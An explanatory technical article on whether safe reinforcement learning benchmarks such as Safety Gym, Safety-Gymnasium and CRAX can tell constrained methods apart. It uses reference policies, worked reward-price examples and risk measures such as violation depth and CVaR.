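# Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning that are too easy to tell methods apart

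## Constrained reinforcement learning and what its benchmarks must tell apart

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the harm the agent may do. A typical test task puts a simulated robot on a flat floor with a goal circle and several round hazard zones. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves somewhere else. The simulator records one unit of cost for every time step the robot spends in a hazard, and reports this cost separately from the reward. The hazards are only markings on the floor, so the shortest path to the goal can run through them.

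*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced this task as part of Safety Gym, a collection of environments for comparing training methods. Researchers call such a collection a benchmark or a suite. A benchmark is useful only if methods that handle danger better get visibly better scores. A task can fail to separate methods because it is so easy that all of them handle the danger, or so hard that none does.

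### The constrained problem

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: given what the agent observes, it assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is one run of the task, which in Safety Gym always lasts 1,000 steps. Write r for the reward at a step, c for the cost at that step, and d for the cost limit, the largest expected total cost per episode that still counts as safe. The problem is then to find the policy that solves

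maximise E[sum of r over the episode] subject to E[sum of c over the episode] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over many episodes. The technical name for a decision problem of this shape is a constrained Markov decision process, and its standard theory goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

Ray and colleagues set d to 25 in all their experiments. Their cost never exceeds one unit per step, even if the robot touches two dangerous things at once, so the limit allows unsafe contact in an average of 25 steps out of 1,000, or 2.5 per cent of the time. A robot can meet this limit by touching a hazard for 25 steps in every episode, or by avoiding hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spending 250 steps inside them in the tenth.

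Some formulations discount future costs, which changes what a given cost limit means. In a discounted sum, a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below one. If γ is 0.99 and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an agent that is unsafe at every step accumulates a discounted cost of at most 100. A limit of 25 on that sum is far looser than a limit of 25 on the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, so two papers that both report "a limit of 25" may be testing different things.

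Constraints can also limit quantities other than the average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as the force limit of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can wreck the hardware. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists a probabilistic constraint, which requires the total cost to stay within the limit with at least some stated probability. The robot that is clean nine times out of ten meets the average limit of 25 but would fail a requirement that 95 per cent of episodes stay under it. Most benchmark results still concern the average, and so does most of what follows.

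The most important property of a task here is whether its constraint is binding, meaning that the policy that earns the most reward would break it. If the constraint is not binding, an agent that ignores it ends up safe anyway, and the task tests only how well a method collects reward. Ray and colleagues trained some agents on reward alone to check that their environments were not "trivially" safe.

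### How methods handle the cost

The simplest approach multiplies the cost by a fixed weight, chosen before training, subtracts the result from the reward, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the difference. Nobody can work out in advance which weight will produce a given level of cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed how sensitive the results can be to this choice. In its experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1, the robot ran up very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A fixed weight will probably fail in one of these two ways on any task where only a narrow range of weights works.

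A Lagrangian method lets the price move. After each batch of experience it compares the measured average cost with the limit and applies the rule

new price = old price + α × (average cost − d), but never less than zero,

where α is a small step size. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier, as mathematicians call this number, as the price of violating the constraint. Suppose α is 0.01, the limit is 25 and the robot currently averages 75. The price goes up by 0.5 at each update. Once the robot has become very careful and averages 5, the price comes down by only 0.2 per update, so the excess caution lingers.

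Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced a well-known weakness to this rule. The Lagrange multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit, and by then it is too high. As a result, both the cost and the multiplier oscillate. Their remedy damps the oscillations by adding two terms to the rule, one for the size of the current violation and one for its trend. The cost can also overshoot if the agent barely moves at first, because it incurs almost no cost and the multiplier is still near zero when it learns to run. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports a run of this kind on an ant-like robot. Mean cost was zero early on, grew as the policy used more of its cost allowance to gain reward, passed the limit between 700,000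 and 900,000 interactions, and then fell back under it. The failure to look for in a Lagrangian method is therefore a burst of violations during training, or a period of needless caution after one. A final score depends partly on where in the oscillation training stopped.

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, to avoid that. At each update CPO considers only policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as a trust region. Among these it looks for the policy that promises the most reward while its predicted cost stays within the limit, and it works out the price afresh every time instead of carrying it over. If no policy in the neighbourhood meets the limit, CPO makes a recovery step that does nothing but lower cost. The method comes with a guarantee. When the trust region has size δ, the expected discounted cost after an update is at most

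d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in expected future cost that the new policy's actions would cause in any state. The formula is less comforting than it looks. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term comes to about 1,400 times ε, while the discounted cost of an agent that is unsafe at every step is only 100. Unless ε is below roughly 0.07, the guarantee rules out nothing. In practice CPO also relies on linear approximations and on estimates from samples. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for the fact that CPO went over the limit on virtually all Safety Gym tasks, where Lagrangian methods more or less held it. The failure to expect from CPO is a steady overshoot, without the waves.

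However the Lagrange multiplier is set, a limit on average cost still allows some terrible episodes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a double-pendulum balancing task to show this. Lagrangian and CPO agents learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to stay safe when starting from others. They met the limit on average, yet some of their episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint. Sauté, short for "safety augmented", aims to keep every episode within the limit. It adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. The budget starts at d and shrinks with every unit of cost. Once it drops below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty instead of the ordinary reward.

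That is a stricter demand, and it can reduce reward. On Safety Gym tasks, most Sauté episodes earned as much reward as Lagrangian ones, but in a few the agent favored safety over the task so heavily that the average fell. The penalty also needs tuning. Sootla and colleagues found fewer violating episodes as they raised it from 0 to 100, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons. A Sauté agent with a badly chosen penalty might therefore behave much like one that ignores cost. The method also does nothing to reduce violations during training.

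Shields act directly on the agent's choice of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two arrangements, in which the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice when it is unsafe. Both require information about what is dangerous before the agent learns it from experience. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that turns a small grid world into a mathematical model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. Near a slippery cliff beside lava, the threshold determines how much distance the agent keeps. With a good shield, there should be almost no violations from the first episode on, and any failures will come from errors or gaps in the model. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022)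 notes that errors in a shield can rule out actions that are both safe and optimal. Such errors would probably reduce reward or keep the agent from reaching its goal. The shield also can't protect the agent from hazards missing from the model.

The average cost of the finished policy hides much of this, including a Lagrangian method's oscillations during training and the one disastrous episode in ten.

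### Several agents

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formulates the same problem for teams of agents as a constrained Markov game. At each step, every agent picks its own action and all agents receive the same reward, but each has its own costs and its own limits on them. The task is to find the set of policies that earns the most shared reward while keeping every agent within its limits.

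In this formula, an agent's cost depends on its own action and on the state of the world. That state depends on what all the agents did earlier, so an agent may exceed its limit because a teammate moved. Some constraints are joint from the start, meaning that they concern the state of the whole team and no agent can guarantee them alone. For example, two robots carrying a tray together must keep it level.

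*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) extended two of the approaches above to teams of agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent a penalty weight that adjusts during training. MACPO, the team version of CPO, updates the agents one after another, and each takes into account the changes the agents before it have just made. Under suitable assumptions, the theory bounds both reward and cost, but *SafeDiSTL* (2026) cautions that sampling error and approximation mean practical updates do not guarantee that every trajectory meets the constraint.

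Teams can also fail in ways that a single robot cannot. All agents may act too cautiously to guard against the others' mistakes, or one may stand still and collect the shared reward while the rest do the work. A multi-agent benchmark should therefore test both coordination and constraint handling. A task tests very little coordination if each agent can stay safe while ignoring the others.

### The suites

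Before Safety Gym, papers on safe exploration used different environments and scoring methods, which made their results hard to compare. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym with 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of danger. Nine more environments contain no dangers and are used for debugging. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The suite defines the costs, but experimenters set the limit on them. Ray and colleagues chose the limit of 25 for their own baselines.

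*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* introduced Safe MAMuJoCo in 2021. The benchmark takes walking robots from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, divides each robot's joints among several agents, and adds obstacles. Episodes again last 1,000 steps.

Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023, partly because the software that connected Safety Gym to its simulator had lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the environments and added robots, camera-based tasks and tasks with a speed limit. They also added multi-agent versions, including velocity tasks in which agents again share one robot's body, but exceeding a speed limit counts as a safety violation. They released a library of 16 algorithms with the suite and ran them across 54 environments.

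The newest of the four is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). It runs the simulation on graphics processors and trains up to 200 times faster than comparable older suites, which makes it practical to repeat experiments many times. It has eight single-agent tasks, and a policy counts as safe if its undiscounted cost per episode stays below 25. Tomilin and colleagues also explicitly aimed for tasks that current methods could not solve right away but could still make progress on.

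That balance depends as much on the cost function and the cost limit as on the environment. Gu and colleagues warned that a loose cost function may not keep the agent safe and that a limit of zero may ruin its reward. They thought Safety Gym and Safe MAMuJoCo had got the balance right, but confirming this requires scores from actual methods.

### Saturation, floor effects and discriminative power

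A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to show reliable differences between methods that do differ. Benchmarks most often lose this ability through saturation, when current methods all score near the best possible value of a measure. They can also lose it through a floor effect, when the task is so hard that all methods score near the worst value.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more exactly. A benchmark is saturated when the top-performing models are statistically alike and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the models are alike but still score well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a later generation of models may end. A floor effect is an extreme case of stagnation. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, nearly half were saturated.

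Akhtar and colleagues also compute an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. If the best model gets 95 per cent of the answers right and the fifth best gets 94 per cent on a test of 10,000 questions, the formula, which deliberately discounts the size of large tests, gives an index of about 0.91, in the "very high" band. If the two scores are instead 31 and 30 per cent, the index rises to about 0.98, although the models fail most of the test. The index on its own shows only that the models' scores are similar, so one has to check separately whether the scores are near the ceiling or the floor. Akhtar and colleagues themselves warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task.

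Applying this definition to safe reinforcement learning takes some care because every task has at least two scores. Ray and colleagues point out that a safety requirement usually has a level beyond which less cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. Methods that stay within the limit therefore tie on safety by design and are ranked by reward. This ranking is fair if the constraint binds, because the better method gives up less reward to comply. If the constraint does not bind, cost is saturated and the differences in reward reflect ordinary learning skill. A reader could easily mistake the resulting spread of scores on the leaderboard for a ranking of safety methods.

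The floor also has more than one form. Every method may exceed the limit, or every method may comply but earn no reward because its agent never learned the task. A table that reports only costs makes the second case look like a success. On five of the eight CRAX tasks, for instance, no method learned a meaningful policy from camera images, not even the one that ignored cost.

A tie in the scores does not prove that the task is too easy. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between training runs, so a comparison with only a few seeds (the random starting numbers of the runs) can miss a real difference. More runs would reveal that difference, whereas on a task that is too easy they would only confirm a tie near the best attainable score. The methods may also be equally good, in which case the benchmark measures them correctly. Akhtar and colleagues note that a saturated task may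 count as solved if it was a valid test.

When methods score about the same on a task, finding out whether they are equally good or the task is too easy requires a second task on which they might perform differently. More runs of the first task can't settle it. Sootla and colleagues came across a clear example when they removed the remaining safety budget from the information their own method gives the agent. On a pendulum swing-up task, the reduced version did about as well as the full one, so that test alone would have suggested that the budget information was useless. On the double pendulum, the reduced version became far too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did much worse at the task. Their explanation is that every swing-up episode began in nearly the same position, so the budget ran down in nearly the same way each time and the agent had little to gain from tracking it.

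## Testing a task with idle, unconstrained and fixed-penalty policies

Before comparing safety methods on a task, a researcher can test the task by running a few simple policies whose handling of danger is obvious. One does nothing, one acts at random, one ignores safety, one receives a fixed penalty for unsafe behavior, and one already knows where the hazards are. Their scores show whether the safety constraint binds and roughly how much reward is at stake.

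### The reference policies

On a navigation task, an idle policy usually stays at its starting point and incurs no cost, so a ranking by cost alone would put it first. Trained agents can produce a similar result. On the harder goal task for a four-legged robot in Safety-Gymnasium, all eight constrained methods that Ji and colleagues tested stayed within the cost limit, but none earned more than 0.28 points, compared with 42 for an agent trained on reward alone.

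The idle policy's reward also matters, because it is not always zero. One CRAX task gives a humanoid robot one point per step plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so a robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points. "Doing nothing" is ambiguous for a legged robot. With its motors off, it falls over, and on CRAX's Walker Pathway task a fall itself has a cost, so it is worth testing both a limp robot and one that holds its posture.

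A random policy's reward is what an agent can earn without learning, and its cost shows how dangerous the task is for an untrained agent. If that cost exceeds the limit, the agent has to learn to avoid danger from the first episode. If it is far below the limit, the agent runs into danger only after learning to move, so low costs early in training are little evidence that a method is safe.

The unconstrained reference is trained on reward alone. If its average cost is within the limit, the constraint probably does not bind. One such agent is not quite enough evidence, since on one CRAX task the standard reward-only algorithm PPO met the limit while another, SAC, exceeded it. The constraint also isn't binding if an agent exceeds the limit only through clumsiness and earns no extra reward by doing so.

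If a policy trained with a fixed penalty does as well as methods that adjust the penalty's weight during training, the task does not test that adjustment. Tomilin and colleagues included such a policy in CRAX, with a weight of 1 on every task. At the hardest level of their speed-limit task for a humanoid, it earned 887 points, while two Lagrangian methods earned 844 and 903, all within the limit, so adjusting the weight brought little or no benefit. But on the easiest level of Point Push, where the robot pushes a block past hazards, the fixed-penalty policy earned only 27 points at a cost of 151, while FOCOPS, a constrained method related to CPO, earned 64 at a cost of 24.

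A different fixed weight might have worked on Point Push, so that failure does not prove that the task requires adaptation. Testing this fairly means trying weights from, say, 0.01 to 100 and measuring how wide the successful range is. Across the suite, the fixed penalty was safe on 88 per cent of tasks at the easiest level, 38 per cent at the middle one and 25 per cent at the hardest. This is good evidence that one weight does not suit every task, but weaker evidence about any single task.

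The last reference is a scripted or planning controller built with knowledge of the hazards, such as a route planner with a map of the floor. If it earns a high reward within the limit, the task is possible, and if every trained method still fails, the difficulty lies in learning. If the controller fails too, either the limit is out of reach or the controller is poor. Trained agents may not be able to match its score, because a map can provide information that short-range sensors cannot.

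### The reward price of safety

These policies make it possible to estimate how much reward an agent must give up to comply. Define the reward price of safety at a cost limit d as

price(d) = R − S(d),

where R is the highest reward attainable when cost is ignored, and S(d) is the highest reward attainable with an expected cost of at most d. If the constraint does not bind, the price is zero.

The reward an agent gives up by behaving safely has to exceed the noise between training runs. Otherwise, safe and unsafe behaviour earn about the same reward, as far as anyone can measure. The agent then has little to gain from taking risks, and even a crude penalty should steer it away from them.

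Neither R nor S(d) can be measured exactly. The reward of any policy that stays within the limit is a lower bound on S(d), so if R is right, subtracting that reward from R overstates the difference R − S(d). A badly trained unconstrained policy gives too low an estimate of R, which understates the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a navigation task has a cost limit of 25. A policy trained on reward alone earns 30 points at a cost of 60. A scripted controller that steers around the hazards earns 27 at a cost of 10. An idle policy earns 0 at a cost of 0. Repeated runs of the same method typically differ by about 2 points.

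The unconstrained policy far exceeds the cost limit, so the constraint appears to bind. The idle policy complies perfectly, so methods can't be ranked by cost alone. The script shows that a safe agent can score well. At first sight, staying within the limit lowers the score by 30 − 27 = 3 points, slightly more than the noise.

Meeting the cost limit requires giving up less than the 3-point difference in reward between the reckless policy and the script. The script's cost is 15 units below the limit, and because the limit applies to the average, an agent can mix the two policies. If it followed the reckless policy in 30 per cent of episodes and the script in the rest, its average cost would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and its average reward would be 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 27 = 27.9. The limit therefore reduces the achievable reward by at most 2.1 points, which is about the same as the noise.

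A fixed penalty would also do well here. With a penalty weight w, the unconstrained policy scores 30 − 60w after the penalty, the script 27 − 10w, and the idle policy 0. The script scores highest for any w between 0.06 and 2.7. A researcher could be wrong about the weight by a factor of ten and still get the same safe behaviour, and a perfect adaptive method would gain only 0.9 points more. This task would expose a method that ignores cost or one that hardly moves, but it could not distinguish a good rule for setting the weight from a rough guess.

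If the best safe controller earned only 14 points, at a cost of exactly 25, it would give up 16 points of reward, eight times the noise. It would be the best policy only for penalty weights between about 0.46 and 0.56, so a fixed weight would have to be right to within roughly 10 per cent. On that version of the task, adjusting the weight during training should visibly improve the results.

### Sweeping the cost limit

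Whether a task passes the test also depends on the limit. The table below shows the best way to comply with several limits in the original example, using only the three known policies.

| Cost limit | Best known way to comply | Reward | Price, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Unconstrained policy in every episode | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | Unconstrained policy in 60% of episodes, script in the rest | 28.8 | 1.2 |
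| 25 | Unconstrained policy in 30% of episodes, script in the rest | 27.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | Script in every episode | 27 | 3 |
| 5 | Script in half the episodes, idle in the other half | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 0 | Idle in every episode | 0 | 30 |

At a limit of 70, the constraint does not bind. At 40 it binds, but the reward lost by complying is too small to distinguish from noise. At 5 the loss looks large enough to measure clearly, but the best known solution sits still half the time, and a more careful script might do much better. One should try to write such a script before adopting that limit. At zero, only the idle policy is known to comply, so the task may be too hard to tell methods apart.

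Sweeping the limit d takes almost no extra compute for the reference policies. Their rewards and costs do not depend on d, so each policy can be run once and its results compared with any limit. Only the adaptive methods need new training runs. The sweep also directly tests adaptation, because a fixed-penalty agent incurs the same cost whether the limit is 15 or 35, whereas an adaptive method should earn more reward under the higher limit.

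Tomilin and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on CRAX with PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, at limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method followed the limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The table shows the same pattern, which arises because an agent can always alternate between two policies. Each extra unit of allowed cost can therefore raise the best attainable reward by no more than the previous unit did. Because the sweep used only one method, it cannot show whether a different limit would change the ranking of methods.

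### Speed limits in OmniSafe

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes the scores needed to apply these checks to Safety-Gymnasium's single-agent velocity tasks. Six simulated robots earn reward for moving forward and incur one unit of cost for each step in which they exceed a speed limit. Four algorithms trained on reward alone had average costs between 448 and 960 on five of the robots, against a limit of 25. A cost of 960 means that the robot was speeding for 96 per cent of a 1,000-step episode. Costs on the sixth robot, Swimmer, were only 107 to 177, but still at least four times the limit, so the constraint binds on all six robots.

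The loss of reward is also large. On the ant robot, the best unconstrained algorithm earned 6,027 points, while PPO-Lag earned 3,262 at a cost of 12. The difference of about 2,770 points is nearly nine times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations.

Results for some of the other robots show how much the estimated loss of reward from obeying the limit depends on the reference. On the one-legged Hopper, a constrained method called CUP earned 1,716 points within the limit. That is 331 fewer than the 2,047 earned by the unconstrained algorithm TRPO, a gap smaller than TRPO's own standard deviation of 447. It is about 1,500 fewer than plain policy gradient, an older and simpler algorithm that happened to earn 3,218. Training time matters just as much. PPO's humanoid earned about 1,100 points after one million steps and about 9,100 after ten million, while PPO-Lag's earned about 6,600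 in the longer runs. Using PPO's short run as the reference would have made the estimated loss negative.

If a safe policy earns more reward than the unconstrained reference, this shows that the reference is weak, because a policy free to ignore cost can always copy a safe one. On the middle level of CRAX's Point Goal task, where a small robot drives to goals among hazards, unconstrained PPO earned 30 points at a cost of 97, while the constrained method FOCOPS earned 73 at a cost of 25. PPO had clearly not found the best policy available to it, so its score is a poor guide to how much reward an agent must give up to be safe on that task.

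### Whether complying takes more than slowing down

A constraint can be easy to satisfy even when satisfying it greatly reduces reward. On a velocity task, speed determines both reward and cost, so limiting speed necessarily limits reward. The agent can comply without detecting hazards or planning a route.

In the standard version of the ant robot task, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed in metres per second, plus one point for staying upright, minus a penalty for effort. The speed limit is 2.62 metres per second. An ant that ran just below it for 1,000 steps would earn at most about 3,620 points before the effort penalty. PPO-Lag's 3,262 is 90 per cent of that, which leaves very little room for a better safety method to score higher.

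The range of workable fixed penalties is also wide. PPO-Lag's finished ant policy, with its slow gait, outscores PPO's once the penalty for each speeding step exceeds about 2.9 points. With a penalty of 100 per speeding step, the slow gait would still score about 2,060. These figures compare only finished policies, and a heavy penalty might still keep an agent from learning to walk.

Slowing down can be hard for a robot with legs, since a gait that works at a run may fail at half the speed, but this is mainly a problem in locomotion tasks. On the easier Point Goal navigation task in Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO earned 27 points at a cost of 46 in Ji and colleagues' OmniSafe runs, and the constrained methods that met the limit earned at most about 19. The robot gives up roughly a third of its reward, a smaller share than the ant does, but it has to sense the hazards and steer around them.

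### Controllers that ignore their surroundings

Research on locomotion without safety constraints had already raised doubts about how hard these robots' tasks are. In 2017 Rajeswaran and colleagues trained very simple policies on such tasks, including linear ones, whose actions are weighted sums of the sensor readings. In 2018 Mania and colleagues also trained linear policies for locomotion, using a random search method.

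Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensor readings altogether. Such a controller is called open-loop, because nothing that happens to the robot feeds back into its plan. Each joint i follows a wave,

target angle = aᵢ × sin(θ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where θ advances at one rate during the swing of a leg and at another while the leg is on the ground. A search procedure tunes the size, timing and offset of the waves, about a dozen numbers in all. A low-level motor controller still reads the joint positions in order to follow the wave.

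The waves did about as well as PPO across five standard robots. They beat every learning algorithm in the comparison on Swimmer, with 356 points against 334 for PPO and 240 for SAC. But on the two-legged HalfCheetah they scored 2,400 points against SAC's 10,538, so the unconstrained task leaves plenty of room for better methods.

A speed limit removes most of that room. HalfCheetah's reward is essentially its speed, so the wave controller's 2,400 points over 1,000 steps correspond to an average of about 2.4 metres per second. That average is below CRAX's most lenient limit for this robot, 3.21, without any safety method. The controller's reward is also about four-fifths of the 2,946 points that PPO-Lag earned on OmniSafe's speed-limited version. Its speed probably varies within each stride, so only a run that records the cost could confirm that it complies.

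Raffin and colleagues suggested combining open-loop motion with feedback, and did not propose that their wave-based controller replace learning. The controller cannot recover from a fall, and random pushes degraded its performance. The locomotion tasks remained in wide use, and Safety-Gymnasium built its velocity tasks on the same family of robots.

In multi-agent research, an open-loop test led to a new benchmark. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, introduced small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on the learning algorithm QMIX, listed randomness among SMAC's features because the enemy's behaviour differs from run to run.

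*SMACv2* (2022) tested open-loop agents, which played these battles observing little more than the time step. On the easy maps they did as well as agents with full observations, and on some hard maps they came close or still won a fair share of battles. On a map called corridor, however, open-loop agents trained with the algorithm MAPPO learned nothing, while agents with full observations succeeded. On another map, open-loop agents trained with MAPPO also learned nothing, but those trained with QMIX did well, so one open-loop agent's failure does not prove that a task requires observation.

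The replacement benchmark randomizes teams and starting positions in every episode. It also gives unit types different attack ranges, which leaves each agent with less information, according to *AIR* (2024). *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) describes another fix, MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps and adds noise to the agents' observations.

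Some suites pass the test without changes. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) compared a robot-arm controller that chose its next skill based on current observations with one that received only the time step, and the second performed worse on the more complex tasks.

On a safety task, the test should record cost as well as reward. If a blind agent stays within the cost limit and earns nearly as much reward as the constrained methods, the task does not require an agent to notice danger. If the hazards are in the same place in every episode, the agent may have memorised a safe route. Rearranging them each episode prevents this, but velocity tasks have no hazards to rearrange.

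## Choosing measures that show how a policy fails

A limit on average cost can treat very different policies alike. Suppose the limit is d = 25 and each unit of cost is a time step spent in a hazard. Policy A spends 20 steps in hazards in every episode. Policy B spends none in 95 per cent of episodes and 400 in the other 5 per cent, so its average cost is also 0.05 × 400 = 20, and both policies meet the limit.

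Which policy is worse depends on what the cost represents. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept a limit on average cost for wear and tear or battery use, for example, but not for collisions with people, where any failure is unacceptable. They measure the share of episodes with no cost. B is much better by this measure, with 95 per cent of episodes free of cost against none for A, but someone who fears a single long failure would choose A.

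In the measures below, a researcher runs N episodes, and episode i has total reward Rᵢ and total cost Cᵢ. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

### How often and how badly episodes exceed the limit

The violation probability is the share of episodes that exceed the limit:

violation probability = (1/N) × Σ 1[Cᵢ > d].

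The violation probability is 0 for policy A and 5 per cent for policy B. It measures how often a policy exceeds the cost limit, but not by how much. Suppose a third policy, C, has a cost of 26 in half its episodes and 14 in the other half, so its average is also 20. Its violation probability is 50 per cent, ten times that of B, but its cost never exceeds the limit by more than one unit.

The depth of violation fills this gap. It is the average excess among the episodes that exceed the limit:

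depth = Σ (Cᵢ − d)₊ / Σ 1[Cᵢ > d].

The depth is 1 for C and 375 for B. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a Lagrangian method that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The method reduced the violation rate by up to 74 per cent and the depth by up to 89 per cent compared with existing Lagrangian methods.

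The worst-tail mean, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), looks only at the worst episodes. Sort the costs from highest to lowest and average the first k of them, where k is a chosen fraction α of N:

CVaR = (C₍₁₎ + C₍₂₎ + ... + C₍ₖ₎) / k, with k = αN.

With α at 5 per cent, CVaR is 20 for A, 400 for B and 26 for C. But at 10 per cent, B's CVaR drops to 200 because half of its worst episodes are clean.

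A related measure, value at risk, can miss B's failures. It is the lowest cost that at least 95 per cent of episodes do not exceed, and for B that is zero. B would also barely pass a requirement that 95 per cent of episodes stay within the limit. CVaR avoids this problem because it averages the costs of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. However, it needs many evaluation episodes. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 for CRAX, and the worst 5 per cent of those is about six episodes.

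Differences like these also appear in published results. In Wagner and colleagues' runs on the hardest Point Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, SB-TRPO and an older method, PCPO, both had an average cost of 18 per episode. However, 68 per cent of SB-TRPO's episodes had zero cost, compared with 81 per cent of PCPO's, so unsafe episodes had an average cost of roughly 56 under SB-TRPO and 95 under PCPO.

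Depth can also be measured at each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets a threshold τ for the cost of each step and adds up the excess, (c − τ)₊, over all steps. This sum reflects depth only if the environment assigns higher costs to deeper violations. In Tomilin and colleagues' Walker Pathway task, the cost rises as a foot lands deeper inside a hazard zone. In Safety Gym's hazard zones, a step just inside the edge has the same cost as a step at the centre, so no measure computed from those costs can distinguish the two.

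Averaging cost over a team of agents can also hide a failure. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) follows a common convention and averages the cost over all agents before comparing it with the limit. If the limit is 25 and one of two robots has a cost of 50 while the other has none, the average is 25 and the team passes. Reporting the highest cost of any single agent would expose the problem.

### Costs during training

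A finished policy's scores leave out whatever happened while it was learning. The simplest measure of that is the total training cost, Σ Cₖ over every training episode k. Dividing it by the number of training steps gives the cost rate, which makes runs of different lengths comparable. The peak cost is the highest average cost at any checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved and evaluated during training:

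peak cost = max over checkpoints t of Ĉₜ,

where Ĉₜ is the mean cost of the evaluation episodes at checkpoint t.

Peak cost identifies methods that go through a burst of violations while learning. Patel and Truong tested Co2PO, in which agents warn each other of predicted hazards, on four multi-agent velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25. Co2PO finished with average costs between 9 and 15, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with costs between 1 and 2, so both ended within the limit. But Co2PO's cost had peaked between 126 and 154, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never went above 4. Patel and Truong accept the early violations in exchange for faster learning, which is reasonable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

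A short spike and a long plateau in cost can have the same peak. Suppose a method averages a cost of 150 per episode for 10 training episodes and 20 for the next 990. Its total cost is 21,300. If it stays at 150 for 500 episodes before dropping to 20, the total is 85,000, about four times as much. Counting only the excess over 25, the totals are 1,250 and 62,500, which differ by a factor of 50.

Tomilin and colleagues use a measure of this second kind, which they call cumulative violation:

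cumulative violation = (1 / (d × T)) × ∫ (Ĉ(t) − d)₊ dt,

where T is the length of training and Ĉ(t) is the policy's average cost after t steps. A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit. They compared four constrained methods on the easiest level of each CRAX task. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent violates the constraint, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on most of them. On the humanoid's speed-limit task its average excess was more than the whole limit.

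All four methods ended up safe on that task, but only FOCOPS never exceeded the limit during training. FOCOPS also barely learned the task, so any measure of safety during training needs to be reported with a learning curve.

It also matters whether one removes the negative values before or after adding up. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes two definitions, which one can write as

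soft violation = (Σ (Cₖ − d))₊ and hard violation = Σ (Cₖ − d)₊.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and three training batches of equal size average costs of 75, 0 and 0. The soft violation is zero, because the two batches that are 25 under the limit cancel out the one that is 50 over it. The hard violation, which counts only the overshoot, is 50. A Lagrangian method whose cost swings evenly around the limit could have almost no soft violation, however wide the swings. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), for example, still uses soft violation in its experiments. The measure suits costs that average out, such as energy use, but not costs that represent collisions.

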